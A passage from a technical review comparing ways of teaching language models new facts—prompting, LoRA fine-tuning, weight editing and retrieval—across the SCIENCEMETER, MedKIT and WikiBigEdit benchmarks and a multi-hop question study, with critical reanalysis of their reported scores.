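In another experiment, models trained on documents about one false claim became worse at telling real entities from invented ones. Overlap may also help explain this result, but no one has tested the connection directly.

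### Side effects with the weights fixed

A finding in the prompt cannot erase anything the model learned, and it stops affecting answers once the text is removed. It also causes less priming. Sun and colleagues put each of their 1,320 texts in the prompt, told the model to accept it as true, and tested the same themes. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker than after training, though still visible for a few keywords such as "electrician". An attached memory that leaves the original weights unchanged also protects unrelated answers, provided it activates only on relevant questions.

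Ripple effects and invented answers persist even when the system supplies the new fact to the model. In tests by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B still got about two thirds of the fact's consequences wrong. In the *MIRAGE* experiments, models tended to make something up when a supplied fact was entirely new to them.

Contradictory statements in the prompt can also cause errors. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models an up-to-date statement along with other stored text. When the other text was unrelated, Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly. When an obsolete statement of the same fact replaced one of the unrelated ones, the model answered only 33 correctly, and all 41 wrong answers matched the obsolete statement. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100 to 87.8 percent. In both cases, the prompt still contained the new statement and indicated which of the two was newer.

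In at least some of these questions, the obsolete statement was a true fact that the model had learned in training, such as that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The drug question is similar because the model's weights and the 2019 report both favor drug B. Deleting the 2019 report would probably make the model answer "drug A" more reliably, but would leave it with no source to cite if a doctor asked why older papers recommend drug B.

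## Five update methods compared on research papers

Update methods differ so much in their side effects that a developer needs to see them tested on the same material. *SCIENCEMETER* tests five methods on research papers, using two open models. It measures what prior knowledge each updated model kept, what it learned and how well it judged later findings.

### Triplets of papers

The researchers collected 1,000 papers from each of ten fields, along with papers that cite them, and dropped any that lacked an abstract or citation data. They grouped the rest into 5,148 triplets, each with a prior paper from before a model's knowledge cutoff, a new paper from after the cutoff to teach the model, and a future paper published later still. In the drug example, these could be the 2019 trial, the 2026 trial and a 2027 trial of drug A at a lower dose.

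There are two tasks. In the judgment task, the model classifies a claim from the benchmark as supported or refuted. In the generation task, the model writes its own claim, and GPT-4o checks it against the paper's abstract.

The benchmark applies all three of its confidence checks to judgments but only one to generated claims, which is whether the model's output states that it needs more information. GPT-4o's ratings of whether an answer sounded confident matched those of human evaluators 75.9 percent of the time, which is modest agreement for a yes-or-no question.

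The researchers split the new papers into practice papers and test papers, and scored only the test papers. They compared five methods:

- Continued pretraining on the test abstracts.
- Instruction-tuning, with all the new abstracts first and questions about the practice papers second.
- Pre-instruction-tuning, which starts with the practice questions.
- Prompting with the new paper's abstract.
- Instruction-tuning and prompting together.

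The LoRA training made one pass over the text in next-token training and four passes in question training.

### Scores on computer science papers

The main comparison covers one field, computer science, and two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-32B-Instruct. In the table, J stands for the judgment task and G for the generation task.

| Model and method | Preserved, J | Acquired, J | Projected, J | Preserved, G | Acquired, G | Projected, G |
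|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, continued pretraining | 85.0% | 37.3% | 34.5% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama, instruction-tuning | 86.3% | 38.9% | 24.1% | 72.2% | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Llama, pre-instruction-tuning | 59.0% | 64.2% | 44.9% | 63.3% | 56.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama, prompting | 68.6% | 43.2% | 48.3% | 14.4% | 84.4% | 23.5% |
| Llama, tuning and prompting | 69.9% | 41.8% | 44.9% | 12.2% | 76.0% | 17.6% |
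| OLMo2, continued pretraining | 89.4% | 18.7% | 16.6% | 82.5% | 68.3% | 13.1% |
| OLMo2, instruction-tuning | 89.5% | 20.3% | 13.8% | 85.8% | 67.7% | 18.9% |
| OLMo2, pre-instruction-tuning | 89.4% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 84.2% | 68.3% | 18.6% |
| OLMo2, prompting | 99.1% | 57.7% | 35.3% | 42.9% | 79.3% | 37.6% |
| OLMo2, tuning and prompting | 96.1% | 46.6% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |

Each of the headline figures (85.9 percent preserved, 71.7 acquired and 37.7 projected) is the average of four best scores, one for each model on each task. For preservation, the four scores are 86.3, 72.2, 99.1 and 85.8 percent. The 99.1 comes from prompting and the other three from instruction-tuning, so no single method preserved 85.9 percent.

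On average across both models and both tasks, instruction-tuning scored highest on preservation, at 83 percent, but scored 46 percent on acquisition and 22 percent on projection. Prompting scored highest on acquisition, at 66 percent, and on projection, at 36 percent, but only 56 percent on preservation.

### Another paper's abstract in the prompt

Although prompting changes no weights, it can harm old knowledge because the prompt contains the new paper's abstract even when the question is about the prior paper. For a benchmark question about whether the 2019 trial found drug B better, the prompt would still include the 2026 report's abstract.

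In the judgment task, OLMo2 preserved 99.1 percent with prompting, about ten points more than with any kind of training. Llama preserved 68.6 percent with prompting, 85 to 86 percent with two of the training methods, and 59 percent with the third. The researchers attribute this difference to size, saying that a larger model is better at ignoring irrelevant text. That fits the finding by Fouilhé and colleagues that larger models rely more on memory. But the two models also come from different developers and had different training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about size.

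The larger model's advantage disappeared when it had to write a claim. On that task, OLMo2 preserved 42.9 percent with prompting and more than 82 percent with every kind of training. Most of its failures were confident errors, probably because it wrote about the abstract in the prompt instead of the paper named in the question. Removing the abstract would restore the old answers, so these scores measure distraction rather than forgetting. A search system that retrieved the prior paper would avoid much of the problem.

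The benchmark favors prompting on questions about new papers because the prompt always contains the right abstract. A real system would have to find the abstract first, which the benchmark doesn't test. Even with the abstract in its prompt, Llama confidently misjudged 50.8 percent of the new claims it had been unsure about. Reviewers approved about nine in ten of the benchmark's claims, so faulty claims can explain only some of these errors, and Llama seems to have had trouble reading the abstracts.

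Adding instruction-tuning to prompting lowered ten of the twelve scores and raised the other two by little more than a point. The researchers attribute this to diminishing returns once a model can use its prompt well. Training may also have made the models worse at using supplied text, as it did for the smallest model in the *MixSD* experiments. The search never fails in this comparison, so the results don't cover the cases where combining the methods should help most. The combination also used ordinary instruction-tuning rather than pre-instruction-tuning, which taught Llama far more in the judgment task.

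### What a confident guess scores

If half the claims are supported, a model that learns nothing from an update but confidently guesses on every claim would get about half of them right. It would score around 50 percent for both acquisition and projection. No method in the table projected that many claims in the judgment task.

It therefore helps to ask how often a model was right when it did commit to an answer. The published shares of unsure and confidently wrong answers make this possible to calculate:

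| Method | New claims, Llama | New claims, OLMo2 | Future claims, Llama | Future claims, OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 56% | 31% | 67% | 46% |
| Instruction-tuning | 58% | 36% | 41% | 44% |
| Pre-instruction-tuning | 71% | 30% | 87% | 51% |
| Prompting | 46% | 95% | 56% | 42% |
| Tuning and prompting | 49% | 87% | 48% | 41% |

With the abstract in its prompt, OLMo2 was nearly always right about new claims when it was confident. Its acquisition score of 57.7 percent is low only because it stayed unsure about 39 percent of the claims. After training, it became confident about more than half of the new claims but got only about a third of those right, which is worse than guessing. This may be because it tended to favor one answer and the claims it had been unsure about were unevenly split between supported and refuted.

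Prompting led in projection because OLMo2 gave definite answers more often, but only 42 percent of those answers were right. It was unsure about 15.6 percent of future claims with prompting and about 64 to 69 percent after training. The papers in a triplet are probably linked by citation, so the new abstract may contain background that makes a model more likely to judge a later paper's claims.

The test also used very few claims. Llama's projection scores are all multiples of 1/29 in the judgment task and 1/17 in the generation task, allowing for rounding, so they almost certainly come from 29 and 17 claims. Llama's 48.3 percent with prompting would be 14 correct claims, and its 24.1 percent after instruction-tuning would be seven. The 87 percent for pre-instruction-tuning would be 13 out of 15. The 87 percent result is the best sign in the data that an update improved judgment of later findings,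 but it needs repeating with more claims, especially as OLMo2 showed no such effect.

Guessing is harder when the model has to write the claim. The best projection scores on that task were 29.4 percent (five claims) for Llama and 37.6 percent for OLMo2. But a vague claim is more likely than a precise one to match a future abstract, so these scores may not reflect much foresight either.

For older and new papers, the generation task produced about four times as many confident errors as unsure answers. The researchers suggest that future methods should skip an update when the model is uncertain about the new content. Some of the imbalance may come from using only one confidence check. After training, OLMo2 never generated a request for more information about these papers, so the benchmark counted every wrong claim as a confident error.

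The main results also lack a control that tests an unchanged model twice. Models can answer differently from one run to the next, so this control would show how many claims appear learned or lost by chance.

### Ten fields

For the comparison between fields, the researchers used one method, instruction-tuning, on Llama in the judgment task.

| Field | Preserved | Acquired | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
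| Computer science | 86.3% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| Medicine | 85.7% | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Biology | 85.7% | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| Materials science | 72.0% | 15.5% | 16.8% |
| Psychology | 85.9% | 22.0% | 39.0% |
| Business | 89.7% | 32.1% | 28.6% |
| Political science | 91.8% | 32.4% | 30.4% |
| Environmental science | 87.2% | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Agricultural and food sciences | 89.4% | 19.6% | 21.9% |
| Education | 89.1% | 18.3% | 48.6% |

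Materials science did badly on all three measures, and political science did fairly well on all three. The researchers also describe environmental science as weak and education as strong on every measure, but the figures only partly support this. Environmental science did better on preservation than half of the other fields, and education ranked seventh of ten for acquisition.

Llama learned the largest share of new claims in computer science, the field the headline figures come from. The average across all ten fields was 23 percent. Medicine had the lowest share, so this method will probably work less well for adding the 2026 drug trial than the computer science results suggest.

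A model specialized in materials science did not do clearly better in that field. HoneyBee-7B, a version of the first LLaMA fine-tuned on materials science texts, preserved 62.6 percent, acquired 18.2 percent and projected 15.1 percent. It made no confident errors on older claims, and its answers on the ones it lost became uncertain. But its base model is much older than Llama-3.1, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of specialization. Testing HoneyBee against its own base model would isolate that effect.

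### Citations and the speed of a field

The researchers suspected that models struggle more in fields where knowledge changes quickly. To measure change, they averaged the citation counts of 1,000 random papers per field, published between October 2022 and September 2023. Fields with higher averages tended to have lower preservation (a correlation of −0.709) and lower projection (−0.736). The correlation with acquisition was weaker, at −0.305.

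Ten fields are too few to be sure of this. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.93 to −0.14. The researchers calculated six correlations, and neither of the two strongest would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Materials science scores so far below the other nine fields on preservation that it may account for much of the first correlation.

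The other three correlations concern how often a field's specialized terms appear in pretraining text. This frequency had almost no correlation with acquisition (0.054). However, the researchers counted the terms in Dolma, a corpus compiled by OLMo's developers, while the scores come from Llama.

Citation counts are also a poor measure of how fast a field changes. *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality* lists nine differences between fields that affect the counts, including the number of papers, the number of authors per paper and how quickly citations arrive. *The Journal Impact Factor* (2018) points to the length of reference lists and the age of the work they cite. Biology and biomedical research papers have almost the same number of references, but the average impact factor (a measure of recent citations per paper) of biology journals is less than half that of biomedical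 research journals.

Marx and Bornmann (2014), in *On the causes of subject-specific citation rates in Web of Science*, attribute most of the difference to which publications a database covers. Humanities papers from 1990 averaged 1.7 citations, compared with 24.7 for natural science papers, although their reference lists were of similar length. The database held far fewer of the works that humanities papers cite. The benchmark's database may have different coverage, but similar gaps could also lower the counts for political science and education.

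The sampled papers were also recent, at most about two and a half years old when the benchmark first appeared in May 2025. Research cited in *The Changing Discourse of Healthism* found that citations peak within two years in areas such as chemistry but keep growing for more than ten in management. Materials science would therefore tend to have higher counts than business at that age, even if both fields revised their findings equally often.

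Early citations carry some information about a field's activity. *The "impact factor" revisited* notes that papers in rapidly growing areas cite much more recent work, and *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) found that papers received more citations in their first two years as the number of publications grew. But a field could grow and gain early citations by adding findings without overturning any.

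Counting reversals would be more direct. Vladika and colleagues did this for medicine by comparing successive Cochrane reviews of the same question. With similar counts for all ten fields, researchers could test whether models do worse in fields where findings change more often.

### Methods and cases left out

*SCIENCEMETER* probably understates how well training can teach a finding, because one pass over a single abstract usually works less well than training on many reworded texts or distillation. Its scores apply to light LoRA training on abstracts. With heavier training, a model could learn more but also forget more. The benchmark also doesn't compare using abstracts with using full papers, though a trial's side effects or patient subgroups may appear only in the full text.

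Weight editing is also missing from the comparison. The researchers wanted to add findings without changing what a model knows about earlier papers, while weight editing is designed to replace a fact. A developer can't use these results to choose between editing and the other methods.

A model could also pass the acquisition test by matching a claim to a title, without using the finding anywhere else. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark for the effects an update should have. It tests whether a model revises outdated beliefs, combines new facts with old ones, brings up a fact when a question only hints at it, and recognizes the gaps that remain in its knowledge. Revising outdated beliefs matters most for drug A, since the model initially favors drug B. MedKIT's dated treatment comparisons are closer to that case than ImprintBench is.

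## Update methods compared on dated clinical and encyclopedic facts

MedKIT's trial results are dated, so Thede and colleagues could teach them to models in order of publication. They divided the 283 comparisons from 2025 onward into 48 weekly batches and used twelve methods to teach the batches to the models. The five models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and two medical models, MedGemma-4B and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B.

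The experiment is only partly like the drug A example. Where trials of the same two treatments disagreed for the same disease, setting and endpoint, the researchers flagged the comparisons as conflicting and left them out of the main experiments. The full benchmark contains 154 such comparisons. Before any update, the models chose the right label for 35 percent of the new comparisons, about the same as guessing among "superior", "inferior" and "no difference". They probably had few firm beliefs to give up, so the results mostly concern novel updates.

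### From recall to recommendation

The first test repeats the question used for the update, so it is much like measuring accuracy on training data. The second rewords the question, and the third reverses the order of the treatments. In the fourth, the model compares the two treatments in its own words. In the fifth, the model recommends a treatment given only the disease and the clinical setting. GPT-4o graded the last two tests on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the grades to scores from 0 to 100.

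The table shows the change in points after updating, averaged over the five models. O-LoRA keeps each batch's matrices perpendicular to those from earlier batches, and SEEKR replays earlier examples. The last two rows are controls in which the prompt always contained the right evidence. Judging by their labels, this evidence was the trial's abstract in one control and a statement of the finding in the other.

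| Method | Direct recall | Paraphrase | Reversed question | Free comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
| AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| IKE | +51 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| LoRA-Merge | +51 | +39 | +20 | −3 | −1 |
| O-LoRA | +63 | +50 | +25 | −2 | 0 |
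| SEEKR | +64 | +51 | +27 | −1 | 0 |
| Keyword search | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Vector search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control: right abstract | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |
| Control: finding stated | +60 | +53 | +16 | +20 | +34 |

These averages are calculated from the paper's results for individual models, and some differ from the figures in its text. The text gives −9 for AlphaEdit's recall. For the three LoRA methods together, it gives +49, +36 and +19 on the first three tests, while the individual results average +59, +47 and +24. Both sets of figures show the same pattern. The twelfth method, a search agent, did about as poorly as the other two retrieval methods.

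Models updated with GRACE or IKE learned to answer the original questions but almost no others. MEMOIR and the LoRA methods worked well on reworded questions, and the LoRA methods did best on reversed ones. A model that ignored the order of the treatments would get about 43 percent of the reversed questions right, if the 2025 comparisons have the same mix of labels as the full benchmark. The models scored 40 percent before the update, so SEEKR's gain of 27 points means that the model learned something about which treatment did better.

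No update method improved recommendations, but this test could easily miss knowledge that a model has. The question names neither treatment, and an answer recommending a third can get the neutral middle score. MedKIT has nearly ten comparisons for each combination of disease and setting, so a third treatment will often be a reasonable choice. The free comparison names both treatments, so it is better evidence of a failure to use new findings. In that test, no LoRA method gained more than 5 points on any model, although the controls show that gains of about 20 points were possible.

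GPT-4o's grades seem reliable enough for these conclusions. On 100 responses, they correlated with the average of two clinicians' scores at 0.83 for comparisons and 0.64 for recommendations. The clinicians' scores correlated with each other at 0.76 and 0.62.

Thede and colleagues also tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and DPO, a preference training method. Both gained less than LoRA-Merge. The methods ranked about the same with daily batches as with weekly ones.

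### What later updates erased

To measure retention, the researchers retested a sample of earlier updates after every second batch. These scores average over all questions with fixed answers, including paraphrased and reversed ones, so GRACE gains only 11 points on new updates in the next table, compared with 46 on direct recall alone. The locality column shows the change on questions about other cancers or settings, and the last column shows the models' loss of general competence on CapTrack, a separate set of tests.

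| Method | New updates | Earlier updates | Locality | General competence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | +11 | −3 | −27 | 35.5% |
| AlphaEdit | −14 | −19 | −38 | 78.7% |
| GRACE | +11 | +13 | 0 | 3.6% |
| WISE | +8 | 0 | 0 | 10.2% |
| MEMOIR | +47 | +17 | +2 | 4.6% |
| IKE | +19 | +2 | +1 | 0% |
| LoRA-Merge | +39 | +16 | −6 | 5.3% |
| O-LoRA | +49 | +21 | −6 | 5.1% |
| SEEKR | +51 | +30 | −4 | 3.5% |
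| Keyword search | +4 | +2 | 0 | 0% |

GRACE learned little but retained it, while MEMOIR and the LoRA methods lost much of their gains. SEEKR retained the most, but it could replay up to 200 earlier examples, enough to cover most of the 283 updates, so it would probably retain less in a longer stream. With so few updates, a developer could retrain on the whole set every week, which none of the twelve methods did. Yang, Tang and colleagues got much better results from fine-tuning when they trained on all the facts together.

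The locality losses from LoRA come almost entirely from Bio-Medical-Llama, which lost 21 to 31 points. The other four models stayed within 1.4 points of their starting scores. Bio-Medical-Llama also lost 9 to 22 points on the free comparison, which suggests that training on one-word labels damaged its ability to write full answers, so it may not have forgotten the other facts.

The competence figures count only declines, so random variation alone would produce a small loss. GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged, shows a loss of 3.6 percent, and the LoRA figures are only slightly larger. The researchers set the figures for IKE and retrieval to zero because these methods don't change the model, so they did not test whether extra text in the prompt made other answers worse.

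### Weak search and strong evidence

Keyword search returned the right abstract among its three results for 40 percent of the direct-recall questions. Having the abstract raised scores on those questions by 28 points, so finding it 40 percent of the time should raise them by about 11, which matches the gain from keyword search. Vector search found the right abstract only 27 percent of the time and did not raise scores.

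Search quality explains the other results less well. Keyword search found the right abstract for 49 percent of the paraphrased questions, which should have raised scores by about 9 points, but scores fell slightly. Thede and colleagues attribute the drop to sensitivity to wording, yet by their own figures the search did better on the paraphrases. Until someone finds the cause, the flat scores on paraphrased and reversed questions are weak evidence against retrieval.

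On recommendation questions, keyword search never found the right abstract because the questions didn't name the drugs. Supplying the right abstract also helped most on these questions, by 40 points. A doctor who asks for the best treatment for a disease doesn't name the drugs either, so a search system would do better to collect every recent trial for that disease and setting than to look for three similar abstracts.

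Older trials made the search harder: retrieval improved substantially when the researchers started with an empty collection instead of one holding all the evidence from before 2025. The search agent, which could revise its query once, found the right evidence more often than a single search did. It still sometimes confused trials of the same disease, misread which treatment did better, or missed that a trial covered a different stage of the disease.

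These controls explain why retrieval looks weak in MedKIT and prompting looks strong in *SCIENCEMETER*, which always put the matching abstract in the prompt. *SCIENCEMETER*'s prompting scores should be compared with MedKIT's control, not with MedKIT's keyword search. The MedKIT models also improved on every test when given the right abstract.

The MedKIT models, like Llama-3.1-8B in *SCIENCEMETER*, often misread abstracts. They answered about 63 percent of the direct questions correctly when given the abstract and about 95 percent when the prompt stated the finding. Storing a one-sentence result alongside each abstract may therefore help. However, the abstract worked better for reversed questions, perhaps because the models copied the label from the stated finding without changing its direction.

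Thede and colleagues gave the right evidence to both Llama-3.1-8B and the stronger Claude Opus 4.1. On questions with fixed answers, switching to the stronger model helped less than fixing poor search results did.

### Half a million changes to Wikidata

Retrieval's advantage is much clearer over a long stream of updates. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches, built from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. The facts range from a city's continent to a medieval mathematician's doctoral advisor.

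They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and xGen-7B. The retrieval system stored every update question with its answer and put the two closest matches in the prompt. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained LoRA matrices for ten passes over each batch. In one version, they merged the result with the earlier weights after each batch:

merged weights = 0.75 × earlier weights + 0.25 × newly trained weights

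If training moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.4, merging would leave it at 1.1, so each new batch interferes less with what the model learned from earlier ones. The table shows average accuracy across the five models and eight batches. "Persona" questions are written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective.

| Method | Updated facts | Reworded | Persona | Two facts combined | Unrelated facts |
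|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 43.3% | 37.7% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| LoRA | 52.8% | 47.2% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3% | 58.3% | 53.2% | 47.4% | 55.7% |
| Retrieval | 97.1% | 84.3% | 72.6% | 48.6% | 54.1% |

Retrieval's score of 97.1 percent mainly measures lookup, because the stored text contained the exact question and its answer. Its scores on reworded and persona questions are more informative, although the paper's text gives lower figures for these (78.6 and 66.2 percent). Those scores also fell for older updates as the collection grew, so a text store can show something like forgetting even though nothing is deleted.

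LoRA with merging raised accuracy by 18 points on the updated facts and by 11 on unrelated ones, so more than half of its improvement may come from learning the style of the answers. The accuracy figures probably include partial credit, because the models scored 45 percent before any update even though the benchmark lists 82 percent of the updates as unsolved.

In Llama-2-7B, the weight-editing methods ROME and MEMIT failed within the first few hundred edits. MEMIT stayed stable when it wrote 10,000 facts in one batch, but accuracy on those facts was lower than the unedited model's. WISE roughly matched retrieval for the first 500 edits, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's level within 10,000. LoRA without merging worked well for about 100,000 updates and then declined. LoRA with merging learned more slowly at first but overtook the unmerged version after that point.

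### Questions that need two facts

None of these methods helped much with questions that combine two updates. For example, a question might ask who makes the product that podcasts are named after, without mentioning the iPod. The WikiBigEdit search found both facts needed only 10 percent of the time, and even when it did, the models often failed to combine them.

Search worked better when the collection held whole passages. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 10,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about events in the United States in 2024, after the cutoffs of their three models. Each question was meant to require several facts. Their system retrieved 20 passages, reranked them with a second model and put the best four in the prompt.

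| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Fine-tuning on questions | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Continued pretraining helped little, even after 20 passes over the text. Fine-tuning on questions scored highest, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions from the same passages that GPT-4 used to write the test questions, so many training and test questions probably asked about the same facts. The fine-tuned models also had a new output layer trained to choose among the options.

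Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options. Fine-tuning raised scores by 41 to 48 points, even though the questions cover established science. It raised scores on the 2024 events by 54 to 56 points, so most of that gain could come from practice with the format. Training on questions about other events would separate the effect of practice from that of learning the facts. Retrieval raised scores by 24 to 36 points on QASC and 38 to 43 on the recent events, which fits the expectation that supplied text helps most when the model couldn't have learned the facts.

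### Time to update and time to answer

In MedKIT, adding a paper to a search index took almost no time, while WISE needed more than 100 seconds per update. The time spent answering questions soon outweighed this difference. Answering every question about one comparison took roughly 2 to 10 seconds with methods that run on vLLM, a fast program for serving models. GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE change how the model computes its answers in ways that vLLM doesn't support, and they took about 100 to 500 seconds. The Gemma models were slow with every method because they didn't run reliably on vLLM in this setup.

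Most of that gap comes from software, since WISE added very little time per question in its original tests. Adding vLLM support for these memories could probably remove most of the delay, but anyone who needs a working system now would have to accept it.

In the WikiBigEdit tests, retrieval roughly doubled the time per question, while LoRA added almost none. Retrieving 100 entries instead of one tripled the time. If training on a finding took 100 seconds and retrieval added half a second to each question, training would take less total time after 200 questions that need the finding, assuming it worked equally well.

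### Why the rankings differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how closely the supplied text or the training data matched the test questions.

| Study | Text supplied in the prompt | Material for fine-tuning | Best at learning new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SCIENCEMETER* | The right abstract every time | Abstracts, plus questions about other papers | Prompting |
| MedKIT | Three abstracts, with the right one present about 40% of the time | The direct-recall question and its answer | LoRA fine-tuning and MEMOIR |
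| WikiBigEdit | Two stored questions with answers, often including the test question | The test questions and answers | Retrieval |
| 2024 events | Four passages | Questions about the same passages | Fine-tuning on questions |

Prompting outperformed fine-tuning in *SCIENCEMETER*, where the prompt included the right abstract and the fine-tuning data had no questions about the test papers. Fine-tuning did better in MedKIT and on the 2024 events, where the training data included questions identical or similar to the test questions. In WikiBigEdit, both methods had access to the test questions, and retrieving answers worked better than training the model on half a million of them. Retrieval also outperformed LoRA in *RAG or Learning*, where the collection contained short, dated statements that were easy to find.

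The number of updates matters most for weight editing. Weight changes grow as edits accumulate, an effect Liu and colleagues analyzed, so a test with 100 edits can miss a failure that appears at 1,000. Newer memory-based editors may work for more edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that its edits remained accessible in different wordings over 5,000 sequential edits, but the WikiBigEdit stream is about 100 times as long.

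AlphaEdit had handled thousands of CounterFact edits in earlier tests, so the number of updates can't explain why it and MEMIT did so badly after MedKIT's 283. The type of fact probably matters too. A CounterFact edit concerns one subject, while a trial result depends on two treatments, a disease, a setting and an endpoint. When Thede and colleagues applied MEMIT to WikiBigEdit facts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-4B, recall rose 38 points and locality fell only 2, compared with 27 in MedKIT.

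Model size could also change how the methods rank. Of the models these four studies updated, only *SCIENCEMETER*'s OLMo2-32B had more than 8 billion parameters, and it judged new claims from supplied abstracts much better than Llama-3.1-8B did. Larger models may also write better searches, which would help most on questions that don't name the drugs. Repeating MedKIT's search-agent test with a current frontier model would show whether the agent's poor results come from the method or from the small models that ran it.
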